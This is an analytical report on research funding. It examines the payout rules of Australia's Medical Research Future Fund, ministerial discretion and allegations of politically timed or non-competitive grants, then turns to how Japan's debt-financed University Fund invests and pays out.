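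The need for planning time is a reason to make the payout predictable, but it doesn't affect how large the payout should be. The Board's yearly timetable is too short for designing good grants, and a 10-year plan solves that problem equally well at A$650 million or A$900 million. The need to preserve capital is an even weaker reason to spend less than the ceiling, because the Board already allows for it when setting the ceiling and often makes a further cut at its discretion. The fund has also held at least A$21.5 billion at the end of each financial year since the last contribution.

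In November 2025 a member of parliament pressed the health minister, Mark Butler, about the underspending. Butler replied that applicants to the fund had better odds than applicants to other schemes. He was right: Times Higher Education puts the fund's success rate at about 21 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for the NHMRC's competitive schemes. But almost four in five applicants to the fund still fail, so the better odds don't justify leaving money unspent.

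Shane Huntington, the chief executive of the Australian Society for Medical Research, suspects another motive. He told Times Higher Education that low payouts spare the government from announcing cuts after bad years, and that the unspent money is "just sitting there in the budget bottom line". The government has not given this as a reason. But he is right about the accounting. The government owns the fund, so a grant from it adds to public spending, while money left invested does not.

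The 2026 *Budget Paper No. 2* treats the extra payouts this way, listing them as new spending in a wider research and development package. The government partly funded that package by taking back A$800.1 million over five years from Australia's Economic Accelerator, a programme that helps universities turn research into products. The fund had earned more than enough to cover the increase in its grants, but those grants still had to compete with other research programmes for money in the Budget.

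## What can the health minister decide?

Australia's health minister decides which subjects the Medical Research Future Fund pays for, who may apply, when applications open and whether applicants have to compete. Officials normally choose the winners, after a committee has scored the applications. Under the Act, the minister could choose the winners too.

### What the Act leaves open

The 2015 Act limits the kinds of organisation that can receive a grant, but it doesn't require a call for applications, an assessment committee or a competition. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel text, senior officials in the health department or the NHMRC must follow the minister's directions when they use the minister's powers to release money and sign grant agreements. Their independence in approving grants is therefore a custom that a new minister could drop.

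The Advisory Board is meant to set a direction for the spending independently of the minister. Its members are the NHMRC's chief executive and up to seven people whom the minister appoints for terms of up to five years. The minister also picks the chair, may give the board written directions on how it works, and may dismiss an appointed member at any time. The Act doesn't specify grounds for dismissal.

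The board renews its strategy every five years and its priorities every two. The 2024 review by the Australian Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury recommended lengthening these periods to six and three years, so that researchers would face fewer consultations. In choosing priorities, the board must weigh how much each disease burdens Australians, how to bring practical benefits to as many people as possible, value for money, and the fit with other research funding. The Act gives the minister no power to rewrite the priorities, and neither house of parliament can overturn them.

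The minister must take the board's priorities into account but need not follow them. The list for 2020–22 had 12 entries, including primary care research, ageing and aged care, and "clinical researcher capacity", and most worthwhile medical projects would fit at least one. The board also wrote that the government didn't have to address every priority.

The duty is easy to meet on paper. It applies to the department's quarterly requests for money from the fund, which are largely for grants that officials have already approved. The Australian National Audit Office, which examines government bodies for parliament, reviewed these requests in its 2021 audit of the fund. The request letters stated that the minister or official had considered the priorities, but didn't explain how.

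### One call, from idea to grant

In practice, the minister's main decision comes at the start, when the department proposes a grant opportunity and the minister approves it. The NHMRC or the Business Grants Hub then runs it. A committee scores the applications against published criteria, and a senior official approves as many of the suitable ones as the budget allows. The department then tells the minister, who announces the winners.

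The auditors sampled 69 grants from 46 grant opportunities up to December 2020. Officials approved the grants in every case but one. In that case the minister approved the list that an independent panel of experts had recommended, and the department told the auditors that no minister had approved grants from the fund on any other occasion. If ministers favoured anyone in those years, they probably did so before the assessors started work.

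Suppose a minister wants to help an institute developing a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness. The institute is imaginary, but the steps are the ones the fund uses.

The minister can first choose the topic. For the fund's research missions, which are long programmes on subjects such as dementia and brain cancer, expert panels draw up plans to guide spending. For other programmes, the department looks for gaps in research and may give the minister a choice of subjects. A call for research on eye disease might attract thirty teams, whereas a call for gene therapies for inherited blindness might attract three, including the institute.

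The size of the grants and the eligibility rules can further narrow the field of applicants. A single grant of A$15 million would suit an institute with a trial ready to begin, while five grants of A$3 million would suit its smaller rivals. The guidelines could also require a hospital partner or matching money from industry, and either condition could exclude a competitor while sounding reasonable. Eligibility can also depend on who runs the call. At the time of the audit, only institutions that the NHMRC had already approved could apply to the calls it ran, while the Business Grants Hub accepted every type of organisation that the Act allows. The department said it was working to remove this difference.

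The minister could also help the institute by telling it about planned calls months ahead, so that it could have its partners and paperwork ready on the first day. The competitive calls in the auditors' sample stayed open for 51 days on average, and 19 of the 33 submissions to the audit complained that deadlines were too short. The department began publishing a calendar of calls in 2021, but left out those it was still developing.

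The minister can also award a grant without a competition. Government-wide rules at the time of the audit called for competitive selection unless a minister or official specifically agreed otherwise, and officials were supposed to record why. The department usually recommended a non-competitive grant because it thought only one organisation had the necessary skills, or because the need was urgent. Here, the minister chose such a narrow topic that officials could truthfully write that hardly anyone else in Australia does this work.

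A one-off grant also faces fewer checks. The department did not put such grants through the risk assessment it used for other grant opportunities. The finance minister has to approve the guidelines if the assessed risk is medium or higher. The department didn't have to publish the guidelines for one-off grants either, although it usually did.

Once a competition opens, the minister has much less discretion. The department sets the scoring scale and suggests committee members, but the NHMRC makes the final decision on who assesses its calls. Committee members don't see applications on which they have a conflict of interest. The minister could add money to a call to fund an applicant further down the list. The minister could also take back the final decision, but would then need written advice on the grant's merits and have to record a reason for approving it.

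By that stage the minister may not need to do anything. If the institute has the best programme among three applicants, the committee will probably choose it, and every assessor will have acted honestly. The records will show a competitive grant that the experts supported.

They would look the same if the minister had chosen the topic because patients with the disease had no treatment. Governments have to choose topics, and any choice helps some researchers more than others. Whether a minister is also choosing the recipient depends on how many teams have a realistic chance of winning. The assessors make the real decision if there are thirty such teams, but if there is only one, the minister has already made it by choosing the topic.

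### How well the safeguards worked

The audit office called the department's management of the fund "largely effective" and was satisfied with how committees assessed applications. Its more serious criticisms concern the decisions that come before this assessment, where the minister has the most freedom.

The audit found no evidence of how the strategy and priorities had shaped the first 10-year investment plan, which set out 20 initiatives. The department told the government which priorities each proposed new initiative would support, but it couldn't show the auditors how it had designed the plan. The priorities were so general that officials could have chosen almost any initiative and then found a priority to match it. Some of the early initiatives were grants to specific organisations.

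The department's advice on individual grant opportunities was also weak. The sample included 22 that the minister had approved by the middle of 2019, and the department named the relevant priorities in its advice on 11 of them. For the 24 approved later, it named the priorities in only two cases, and in 13 it mentioned neither the strategy nor the priorities. Officials generally cited the 10-year plan instead, but the auditors also found problems with that plan. The department began including the priorities again in early 2021.

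This leaves very little evidence that the priorities influenced what the minister approved. It doesn't prove that he ignored them, since he could have read them without a reminder.

For more than six months in 2021, the Advisory Board's only member was the NHMRC's chief executive. The terms of all its appointed members ended on 28 February. The department had warned the health minister, Greg Hunt, the previous November, and he had agreed to a process for filling the seats by March. The next members' terms began on 10 September, according to the Australian Government Directory's *Australian Medical Research Advisory Board*.

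The auditors found that, because of the vacancies, work on the next five-year strategy had not begun. That strategy expired in early November 2026, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Medical Research Future Fund Strategy and Priorities consultation webinar* (2026), so it must have taken effect in November 2021. The new members therefore had about two months to consult the public and settle the strategy.

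A shorter gap followed in 2026. The members' terms ended on 28 February, and the government appointed the present board on 27 March, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Australian Medical Research Advisory Board (AMRAB)*. The existing priorities stay in force while seats are empty, so grants can continue. This protects researchers but gives a minister little reason to fill the seats quickly until the priorities are about to expire.

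Even a full board had a limited role at first. By the time of the audit, no minister had asked for its advice on anything beyond the strategy and priorities. The board met 14 times between May 2016 and October 2020, and the department published accounts of only two meetings.

The Australian Department of Health's *Australian Medical Research Advisory Board Terms of Reference 2026-2031* (2026) give the board more to do. Each member must now sit on at least one assessment committee or advisory panel, and the board is expected to help plan the research missions. Members can't receive new grants from the fund while they serve, but the ban doesn't cover their employers, and the chair and deputy chair each run a large medical research institute in Melbourne. Giving the board more influence would limit the minister, but some of that influence would go to people whose institutes can apply for the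 money.

The government still sets priorities of its own. In 2026 it announced the first research priorities for the fund's extra money, based on the new national health and medical research strategy, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The Advisory Board was consulting on its own draft strategy and priorities the same year.

### The Australian Research Council vetoes

Rejecting a named project is a much more visible use of a minister's power. The Australian Research Council funds university research, mostly outside medicine, and for years the education minister had the final say on its grants. In December 2021 the council recommended about 600 projects, and the acting minister, Stuart Robert, rejected six. All six were in the humanities, and together they were worth A$1.38 million.

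Robert cited the national interest and value for money. Times Higher Education reported from a later Senate hearing that the council's chief executive had already judged all six projects to be in the national interest, and that there were no criteria for deciding that they were poor value. The other applicants got their results on Christmas Eve, about a week before their funding was due to start.

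Robert rejected only one project in a hundred, but the research community was outraged. Researchers knew which projects he had refused and whose advice he had overruled, and senators could question the government about his decisions. A minister who writes a narrow call for applications does not overrule anyone's advice, so senators have no rejected recommendation to ask about.

Parliament changed the law governing the council in 2024. A board appointed by the education minister now approves most of the council's grants. The minister still approves some large investments and can block a grant on national security grounds, but can no longer reject an ordinary project as poor value.

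A similar reform would do less for the Medical Research Future Fund, where officials already approve the grants. It would still be worthwhile, because it would make their independence a rule rather than a custom. But the minister would continue to choose the topics, eligibility rules and invited applicants.

Moving the work to the NHMRC would not be enough either. The new national strategy would bring together the management of the fund and the NHMRC's grants, according to the Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences' *Academy welcomes National Health and Medical Research Strategy*. But under the present Act, NHMRC officials who use the minister's delegated powers have to follow the minister's directions, as health department officials do.

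### The case for discretion

Voters can remove a government that spends public money badly, but not an assessment committee. Amanda Stoker, a government senator, defended the vetoes on similar grounds, telling the hearing that the government made "no apologies" for seeking value for money. She also mocked an A$449,000 project on how climate shaped Elizabethan theatre.

Her argument works better for choosing topics than for choosing projects. Scientists have no special authority to decide whether Australia should spend more on dementia or on childhood cancer, because that is partly a question of values. But comparing the designs of two dementia trials is a technical task, and a minister will rarely know more about it than the committee.

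Ministers can also direct money to patients whom researchers neglect. An evaluation of the fund's clinical trials programme, cited in the 2024 review, found that the fund had become a dominant source of support for rare cancer research that might not get money elsewhere. A review of the fund's brain cancer mission found that the extra funding had drawn more cancer researchers into the field. These are benefits of choosing topics centrally, though ministers share the credit with the expert panels that help guide the missions.

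Central choice can also overlook some conditions. Stephen Gilbert and colleagues, writing in the *Medical Journal of Australia* in 2021, found that the fund's grants up to September 2019 closely followed the number of deaths from each disease, while many conditions that disable people without killing them received little. Sixteen of the 33 submissions to the audit included a similar complaint about conditions such as asthma and psychiatric disorders.

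The argument from speed is stronger. The fund made 75 grants for coronavirus research in 2020 and 2021. The Advisory Board left its priorities almost unchanged for 2020–22, partly because it couldn't consult widely during the pandemic. If the fund had had to wait for the board, it would have responded too slowly. But an emergency justifies quick decisions only while it lasts, and most of the fund's money goes to programmes that the government plans years ahead.

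Voters can hold a minister to account only for decisions they can see. The Act requires the minister to publish the amount and recipient of every grant, and to report to parliament after each set of priorities ends, but not to reveal who suggested a topic or why a particular grant involved no competition. Nineteen submissions to the audit called the selection of grant opportunities unclear, and seven of these added that this created an impression of bias. The department had warned the minister that researchers might see non-competitive grants as favouritism. If ministers had to publish the department's advice on each call when it opened, they could still choose topics freely, and researchers could check whether a narrow call had a good reason.

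## Were the Australian grants allocated politically?

Critics of Australia's Medical Research Future Fund accuse the government that created it of timing grants for elections, choosing recipients without a competition, rewarding groups that lobbied, and steering money to favoured electorates. Critics often make these accusations together. In March 2019 Catherine King, then Labor's health spokeswoman, warned against treating the fund as an "election slush fund", as Times Higher Education's *Australian pre-election spending splurge sparks political interference fears* (2019) reported. But each accusation can be true without the others. For example, a grant announced the week before a vote may have gone to the best of fifty applicants, and a grant made without a competition may have gone to the only laboratory that could do the work.

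Most of the evidence concerns Greg Hunt, health minister from January 2017 to May 2022. It is strong on timing, fairly strong on the lack of competition, and weak on lobbying. The evidence on electorates rests on one suspicious grant.

### Announcements before elections

Australians voted on 18 May 2019. By 20 March, the government had promised almost A$1.4 billion from the fund in three years, more than half of it since the start of February, according to an independent website's tally that Times Higher Education cited. Ross (2019), in *Suspicion around medical research funding abounds, as hype trumps disclosure*, counted A$580 million of announcements in the month after 19 February, or about A$20 million a day. The fund had A$222 million to spend in the whole financial year, but the government could promise more because it was spreading many of the programmes over ten years.

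Some increase was due anyway, because the fund was still receiving capital and its yearly grants were roughly doubling, but the promises grew about twice as fast. A biomedical researcher, whom Times Higher Education did not name, said the government had moved faster than its own timetable to leave little for Labor to distribute if it won. If so, the rush also took decisions away from the next government.

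Voters had little to check the announcements against. Ross found that the government had not yet tabled the list of grants that the fund's Act requires every two years, or published details online each time money left the fund's accounts. The health department had released a list of recipients, but it didn't show when the grants began, how long they would run or which ones were still under negotiation.

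The missing report covered priorities that expired in November 2018. According to the Australian National Audit Office, it reached parliament ten months later, in September 2019, four months after the election. The next two reports took about seven and six months. Even at that pace, the first report would have appeared around election day, so Hunt may not have held it back deliberately, although his own announcements were not late.

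On the day before the vote, Hunt announced another batch of grants, worth about A$1 million each. Campus Morning Mail's *Even before it was re-elected Greg Hunt was announcing MRFF grants* lists ten, for work on subjects such as epilepsy, stroke and the Zika virus. He used Liberal Party letterhead and made the money conditional on re-election. This respected the caretaker conventions, which discourage a government from making major commitments during a campaign, but it also made the grants campaign promises. Ten grants of similar size look more like the results of a competition than separate favours, but if assessors had already picked the winners, it is hard to see why the money should have depended on the election result.

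Before the 2022 election, the department planned a call for applications around a political timetable. On 23 December 2021 Masha Somi, who ran the department's research office, emailed colleagues an outline for research on relieving hospital emergency departments. Her email is in the Australian Department of Health's *FOI 4305* (2023), a set of documents released under freedom-of-information law. She wrote that the minister wanted applications to close in March 2022 and results in April, with an election due by May. The department had already allocated all of that year's money, so she proposed taking up to A$24 million from a delayed programme on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that can prevent some inherited diseases.

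Emergency departments were under strain, with visits rising by 3.2 per cent a year according to Somi's notes. But because the grants were to run for up to five years, delaying the results from April to June would have made little difference to patients. It would have mattered a great deal to a government that wanted something to announce. The emails show the timetable Hunt wanted, but not whether the assessors kept to it.

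The charge of electoral timing is justified, but this is the least harmful of the four alleged practices. Ministers of all parties save good news for campaigns, and the timing of an announcement does not change who wins a competition. A rushed call for proposals is worse because it favours teams that already have one written.

### How much of the money went out without competition

In July 2023, The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald published an investigation of the fund. It found that the fund had awarded half a billion dollars in grants without competition, according to *The Coalition's 'unusual' $20 billion research fund*, an episode of the newspapers' podcast The Morning Edition. One headline referred to "captain's picks", an Australian phrase for a leader's personal choices. The department had told a Senate committee that about 90 per cent of the fund's grants followed a competition.

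Both figures can be right, and the 2021 audit is the best guide to why. The auditors sampled 69 grants from 46 grant opportunities and also looked at every opportunity up to June 2021. They accepted the department's figure of 90 per cent, but found that only 64 per cent of grant opportunities had been competitive.

The table also includes figures from the Australian National Audit Office, the press and the department. The 2023 estimate divides the newspapers' figure of half a billion dollars by the A$2.6 billion the fund had allocated by then. That total comes from The Conversation's *Medical Research Future Fund has $20 billion to spend*.

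| What is counted | Share that was competitive | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | About 90% | To mid-2021 |
| Dollars, according to the department | About 82% | To March 2019 |
| Dollars, estimated from the newspapers' figure | About 81% | To July 2023 |
| Grant opportunities | 64% (91 of 142) | To June 2021 |
| Sampled opportunities, by the department's public label | 85% (39 of 46) | To December 2020 |
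| Sampled opportunities, by their own guidelines | 70% (32 of 46) | To December 2020 |
| Sampled opportunities described as "open competitive" | 13% (6 of 46) | To December 2020 |

A competition usually produces several grants, while a direct offer usually produces one. The 91 competitive opportunities led to about 600 grants, or between six and seven each, and the other 51 led to about 70. Counting grants therefore makes the fund look more competitive than counting opportunities. Competitions produced about 90 per cent of the grants, so most winners got their money that way, but more than one in three of the calls the minister approved involved no competition.

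Most of the gap between 39 and six, which looks like the audit's most damaging result, comes from how the guidelines labelled the competitions. They described 26 of the 46 sampled opportunities as "targeted" or "restricted" competitions. Nearly all of these were calls that the NHMRC ran for institutions it had already approved, including the country's main research universities, and teams still had to compete. Another two opportunities funded fellowships that relied on the NHMRC's own peer review. Adding these 28 to the six open competitions makes 34.

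The real problem is the remaining five, which the department called "competitive pre-qualified" because the recipients had once won a competition elsewhere, such as the NHMRC's process for accrediting health research centres. The guidelines treated these grants as one-offs, and the department had offered four of the five to a single organisation. Accreditation shows that an organisation is good in general, but not that its next project is better than anyone else's. If these five don't count as competitive, the competitive share of sampled opportunities falls from 85 per cent to 74 per cent.

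### The share of the dollars

About four-fifths of the money seems to have been awarded competitively. The department's figure for 2019 and the estimate for 2023 agree closely, although they come from opposite sides of the argument. The true share could be lower. If the fund had made all the direct grants in the newspapers' count by June 2021, when its total was A$1.78 billion, only 72 per cent of the money would have been awarded competitively by then. The true share would also be lower if the newspapers, like the department, counted pre-qualified grants as competitive.

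Either way, the direct grants were probably at least twice the size of competitive grants on average, since they made up about a tenth of all grants but about a fifth of the money or more. A discussion paper on the fund's priorities had set a target of 10 per cent of funding for grants without an open contest, but Ross reported in 2019 that the actual share was 18 per cent.

Researchers may well have competed for some of the directly awarded money later. The department gave grants to three organisations to start and manage research projects in particular fields. One received three grants worth A$154 million in total. Another received A$10 million and funded ten projects on preventing disease, which it ranked by how well they met the programme's aims. But the government had still chosen which organisations would run any competition, and A$154 million is a lot to entrust to one of them.

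Some people outside the department defended direct grants. Vlado Perkovic, then president of the Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes, told Times Higher Education that an emerging disease sometimes calls for a rapid response. He also thought the concerns were overblown, since the experienced NHMRC had managed most grants. Even some critics thought Hunt chose well. A source told Ross that many of his personal choices were "pretty good picks", including grants to health research centres that the NHMRC had accredited but nobody had funded.

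That is a fair defence of the choices but not of the method, because without rival applications no one can tell whether a good pick was the best one available. The auditors similarly suggested holding competitions even where only a few organisations had the expertise, to avoid both bias and the appearance of it. The Advisory Board had already called for a "structured contestable process" in the fund's principles, which Hunt endorsed.

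### Groups that lobbied

The newspapers also reported that some of the half-billion went directly to charities that had lobbied the government. The department had labelled four of the 46 opportunities in the audit's sample "patient-led", a category of direct grant. According to Ross, Hunt's department supported similar causes, matching A$500,000 that Rotary clubs had raised for a malaria vaccine and backing research on motor neurone disease in partnership with an organisation led by a former footballer who had the illness.

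Recipients of direct grants very likely lobbied for them, because without an advertised competition somebody has to bring a project to the government's attention. Their lobbying is therefore weak evidence that the grants were allocated politically. A list of the groups that lobbied and got nothing would be more useful. The charge of political allocation would be serious if most of those groups had proposals as good as the winners', or if the winners had closer ties to the governing parties.

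There are also decent reasons to listen to charities, which know what patients need and bring in private money when the fund matches their fundraising. But doing so disadvantages patients whose disease has no famous advocate. In *A comparison of the distribution of Medical Research Future Fund grants* (2021), Gilbert, Buchbinder and colleagues found that the fund's spending followed deaths and not disability. Successful campaigns by cancer charities could be one reason. Another could be that the country's strongest laboratories work on cancer. The study wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

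### The Burnie grant and the question of electorates

All four charges can be made against one small grant. In June 2018 Hunt's officials prepared him to announce A$2.4 million for the University of Tasmania to study preventive health in rural areas. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *FOI 4463* (2023) contains the briefing, dated 12 June, and notes for a speech on 14 June in Burnie, a town in north-west Tasmania. According to the notes, Hunt was to appear with the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. Burnie is in Braddon, a marginal seat that was due to hold a by-election on 28 July because its Labor member had resigned in May.

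The university had sent its proposal to the minister's office, and no other institution could apply. The officials warned Hunt that researchers might criticise a direct award "in the absence of a structured contestable process" and think it broke the fund's principles.

The NHMRC released guidelines on 28 September and accepted an application between 3 and 17 October. The application period opened almost four months after the planned announcement. A committee drawn from several government departments was to assess the application, and a health department official was to make the decision in early November, in consultation with Hunt's office. The official seems unlikely to have turned down a grant that the prime minister had come to Tasmania to celebrate.

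The grant may instead have been a concession to Tasmania, since the briefing says the government had committed the money during negotiations with the state over a national health agreement. Need may also explain it, because Tasmania's north-west has poor health and little research. The case shows that the system allowed a grant like this, but it doesn't show that such grants were common, and A$2.4 million is barely 0.1 per cent of what the fund had awarded by mid-2021.

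The Burnie grant also exposes a weakness in the official defence, which relies on the audit's "largely effective" verdict and on Hunt having approved grants himself only once, when he signed off the first seven from a mental health programme in 2018. The department told his successor in a 2023 briefing, part of the Department of Health and Aged Care's *FOI 4644* (2023), that no minister had ever approved a grant against officials' advice. All of this could also be true of the Burnie grant, which an official was to approve after an assessment under published guidelines. The audit tested how the department ran its procedures, mainly using the department's own records, so a grant would usually pass even if a minister had chosen the recipient before the procedure started.

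Nobody appears to have tested the fund's grants as a whole for electoral bias. The audit did not do so, Gilbert and colleagues looked at diseases, and the newspapers complained about competition and lobbying. The Australian Department of Health's *Medical Research Future Fund Report on Chief Investigator data* (2024) breaks down 5,969 applications by features such as the applicants' age, gender, research area and location, but not by electorate. It also covers only competitive calls, so it omits the grants over which a minister had the most control.

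The department publishes each grant's recipient and selection process, so it is possible to test for political bias. A simple map of grants by seat would mislead, because most of the money was bound to go to the few seats with large universities and hospitals, whoever was minister. By June 2021 only 78 institutions had received any money, and 13 of them held 72 per cent of the grants, while the House of Representatives had 151 seats. A better test would be whether direct grants went more often than competitive ones to seats that the government held narrowly or hoped to win. There were only about 70 direct grants by mid-2021, so this test could detect a large bias but probably not a modest one.

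There are reasons to expect less geographic bias than in other programmes. A government can put a sports pavilion or a car park in almost any electorate, but it can't easily put a gene-sequencing laboratory there. Of the ten grants that Hunt announced on the eve of the 2019 election, three were for institutions in Parkville, part of an inner Melbourne electorate that the Greens had held since 2010. If Hunt was seeking votes, he was more likely to win them from people across the country who cared about stroke or epilepsy. Finding no bias towards particular electorates would therefore not rule out political motives.

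The 2022 emergency department call divided money evenly by place, with one grant of up to A$3 million for each of the eight states and territories. The second-best team in Victoria could therefore lose to a weaker one elsewhere. An even split makes some sense for research on hospitals, which the states run. Somi's outline also required a letter of support from the state health department. Just over two hours later, someone replied asking her to remove that condition. The federal health department redacted the sender's name but describes the file as correspondence with Hunt's office. Dropping the letter saved time, but it also meant that state governments, most of them Labor, had no say in which project their hospitals would host.

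In *New politics: Preventing pork-barrelling* (2022), the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, examined whether federal and state grants showed signs of pork-barrelling, which means spending public money to win votes in particular places. It found that government-held seats often did better than others where ministers had discretion over the recipients. These findings suggest why the lack of a test for the medical fund matters, but they are not evidence about the fund itself, since research money is much harder to spread across chosen seats.

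The institute recommended that ministers set up programmes and their criteria, and let officials choose the recipients. The medical fund already formally worked this way, but the Burnie grant shows that this separation achieves little when the minister can approve a grant call open to only one applicant.

### What has changed since 2022

Labor won the May 2022 election, and the new health minister, Mark Butler, ordered a review of how the fund and the NHMRC's grants were governed. The review began before the newspaper coverage. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Charting the way forward for medical research funding* gave 14 July 2023 as the deadline for submissions, and the first article appeared two days later. Officials had briefed Butler on a proposal for a national research strategy as early as January. The review was mainly about coordinating two funders that did similar work,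 and favouritism was at most a part of it.

Newspaper coverage prompted Monique Ryan and other members of parliament to write to Butler and the finance minister on 21 July 2023, asking them to amend the fund's Act. They wanted it to be unlawful for a minister to award a grant that didn't meet published merit criteria. They also wanted a quarterly report to parliament on any grant that wasn't handled as officials had advised, and regular publication of how the money was spent.

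The department advised Butler that existing rules largely covered these points, but its advice on one of them was inconsistent. The suggested talking points stated that ministers must already report to parliament when they fund a grant against advice, but the table in the same briefing describes an annual report to the finance minister.

Monique Ryan's amendments would have helped, but requiring ministers to follow grant guidelines does little if they can approve guidelines written for one applicant. The Burnie grant had published criteria, the university's application presumably met them, and officials didn't recommend against it. The law would also need to require an open call, except in emergencies. Ryan later won a larger payout for researchers, which she celebrates in *A Win for Medical Research and for Australians' Health* (2026), but her changes to the Act do not appear to have passed.

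Practice has changed more than the law. The department reportedly awarded every grant by competition under the priorities for 2022 to 2024, the period covered by the Australian Department of Health's *Financial assistance to support the Australian Medical Research and Innovation Priorities 2022-2024* (2025). Despite the earlier trouble with labels, "competition" probably means more here than it did in 2021. The auditors had recommended that the department's public descriptions of grants match the grant guidelines, and by August 2023 its website used the categories in the government's grant rules, including "one-off" and "targeted non-competitive". These categories would make it harder to present a pre-qualified grant to a single organisation as competitive.

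A narrow call would still count as competitive, however. The draft guidelines for the 2022 emergency department grants described them as "targeted competitive", even though each state could win only once and the minister had set the timetable. Making every grant competitive rules out another award without competition, like Burnie, but a call could still suit a favoured team or open in time for an election.

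One improvement began before Labor took office. By early 2022, the draft guidelines allowed eligible organisations that were not on the NHMRC's approved list to register to apply for calls run by the NHMRC. This reduced an advantage for established institutions that was unrelated to ministers.

None of these improvements appears to be in the Act. The preference for competition still rests on the government-wide grant rules, which allow exceptions. Officials could narrow the eligibility rules again or go back to looser labels without asking parliament. The 2026 national strategy would bring the management of the fund and the NHMRC's grants together, but a later government could drop it unless parliament writes it into law.

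The protections that do have the force of law are the minister's duties to consider the Advisory Board's priorities and to disclose the grants. Both already applied in 2018 and 2019, but they didn't stop the Burnie grant, and the report on that period reached parliament after the election.

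## How does Japan's University Fund work, and who benefits from it?

Japan's ¥10 trillion University Fund was financed mostly with loans, whereas Australia's medical research fund has none to repay. The Japanese government provided ¥1.11 trillion in capital, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) borrowed the other ¥8.89 trillion from a government programme that sells bonds and lends the proceeds to public bodies. Because JST must repay this debt, it invests cautiously and has to keep much of its profit.

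### The debt and the limit on risk

According to its latest annual report, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) took out seven 40-year loans between March 2022 and March 2023, at interest rates of 0.05 to 0.3 per cent. JST pays only interest for the first 20 years and starts repaying the principal in the financial year beginning in April 2041. Equal annual repayments would exceed ¥440 billion, according to 谷口 (Taniguchi, 2026), in *大学ファンド、2025年度最高益でも次の試練は「金利」か*, an analysis for the research institute of the insurer Dai-ichi Life.

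Interest will become a problem much sooner, because the government resets the rate on each loan every five years. Taniguchi estimates that JST now pays about ¥11.6 billion a year in interest. In July 2026 the government was charging 2 per cent on a comparable new loan, and at that rate interest on the whole debt would be about ¥178 billion a year.

The largest loan, of ¥4 trillion, dates from March 2022. The Ministry of Finance (2026) puts the first rate resets in the financial year 2026–27, while Taniguchi expects them to affect the fund from 2027–28. Both dates are consistent with a reset after five years, in March 2027, the last month of the financial year. If the rate reset to 2 per cent, the yearly interest on this loan would rise from ¥2 billion to ¥80 billion, slightly more than the total grants the fund had approved by March 2026. Higher rates would also raise income from newly bought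 bonds, so the net cost would be smaller.

The government limits how much risk JST may take but lets it choose the investments. JST's portfolio may be no riskier than a model portfolio of 65 per cent global shares and 35 per cent global bonds. JST measures that risk as the standard deviation of the model portfolio's returns, using 25 years of monthly data. Within the limit, JST tries to earn as much as possible. It may buy assets outside the model portfolio, such as property and stakes in private companies, but it may not use the fund to pursue other government policies.

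JST is still far from its planned mix of investments, which it has until March 2032 to reach. It keeps the planned mix secret so that markets don't move before it buys. In March 2026 the fund held 57 per cent of its money in bonds, 29 per cent in shares and 14 per cent in other investments, mostly private ones.

This caution makes sense for a fund with so much debt. In its first years, a fall of just over a tenth in the value of its investments would have left it owing more than it owned. Profits have since built a larger cushion. Taniguchi puts the fund's assets minus its loans at ¥3.37 trillion in March 2026, or 27.5 per cent of its investments.

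Exchange rates are another risk, because JST owes yen but holds about 88 per cent of its investments in foreign currencies. By March 2026 it had protected 42 per cent of those foreign holdings against currency movements. If foreign currencies lost a tenth of their value against the yen, the unprotected part would lose about ¥630 billion, or almost a fifth of the cushion.

JST's cautious preference for bonds probably reduced the fund's return by about 6 percentage points in 2025–26, a very good year for shares. The fund returned 10.7 per cent. The yardstick portfolio returned 21.8 per cent in yen, or 9.9 per cent with full currency protection, and would have returned roughly 17 per cent with about the same currency protection as the fund.

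A committee of up to five outside experts monitors how the fund invests. *大学ファンドの運用に係る制度概要等* (2024), an outline of the rules from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), describes the committee as independent of JST's executives. But the education minister appoints its members for only two years at a time, and JST publishes the minutes after seven years. JST also reports directly to the minister if the fund suffers a large loss or its assets fall below the value of its loans.

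### Why the cap is ¥300 billion

In August 2021 the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation set the principles for the fund. It judged that creating world-class research universities would take about ¥300 billion a year in the long run, or roughly US$1.9 billion at the March 2026 exchange rate. This amount became the fund's annual payout limit.

The cap equals 3 per cent of the original ¥10 trillion. Once JST has built its intended portfolio, it must therefore aim to earn at least 3 per cent a year plus inflation. According to Taniguchi, the education ministry assumes long-term inflation of 1.99 per cent, which makes the target 4.99 per cent.

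The government set the cap at ¥300 billion in March 2022 prices. It rises with consumer prices and came to ¥329.7 billion for 2025–26. In this respect Japan plans for inflation better than Australia, whose rule protects only the nominal value of the capital. But the cap doesn't guarantee universities any particular sum. Profits above the cap stay in the fund, where they add to the money available for repaying the loans.

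### How a loss on paper left money for grants

The table combines figures from JST's *FY2022 Annual Report* (2023), *FY2023 Annual Report* and *FY2024 Annual Report*, and from the latest report. The realised result for 2021–22, when JST invested for only one month, comes from Taniguchi. Amounts are in billions of yen.

| Financial year | Profit or loss at market value | Return (%) | Realised profit or loss | Balance at end of March | Grants approved |
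|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 9.5 | 0.3 | −6.1 | 5,118.6 | – |
| 2022–23 | −60.4 | −2.2 | 74.2 | 9,964.4 | – |
| 2023–24 | 993.4 | 10.0 | 116.7 | 10,964.9 | – |
| 2024–25 | 188.2 | 1.7 | 256.0 | 11,105.6 | 32.1 |
| 2025–26 | 1,182.2 | 10.7 | 315.8 | 12,254.2 | 46.6 |

The fund's balance nearly doubled in 2022–23 because the rest of the loans arrived, but the investments lost ¥60.4 billion that year as central banks raised interest rates and bond prices fell.

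JST pays grants out of realised profit, however, which is interest, dividends and gains or losses on assets it has sold, minus its costs. By that measure it made ¥74.2 billion in the same year. This excludes ¥125.9 billion of losses on assets the fund still owned. After covering the small realised loss from 2021–22, JST had about ¥68 billion to carry forward. It made its first grants in 2024–25, as planned, so the early loss neither delayed the grants nor reduced the money for them.

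In 2024–25, by contrast, the investments gained only ¥188.2 billion, but realised profit rose to ¥256 billion because JST turned some of its earlier paper gains into cash. By March 2026 it had another ¥1.5 trillion in unrealised gains.

JST can therefore influence how much money is available for grants by deciding when to sell investments. This could help it keep grants steady through a bad year. But the fund could also report a healthy profit by selling investments that had gained value while its others were losing it, so the realised figure can be misleading without the market one.

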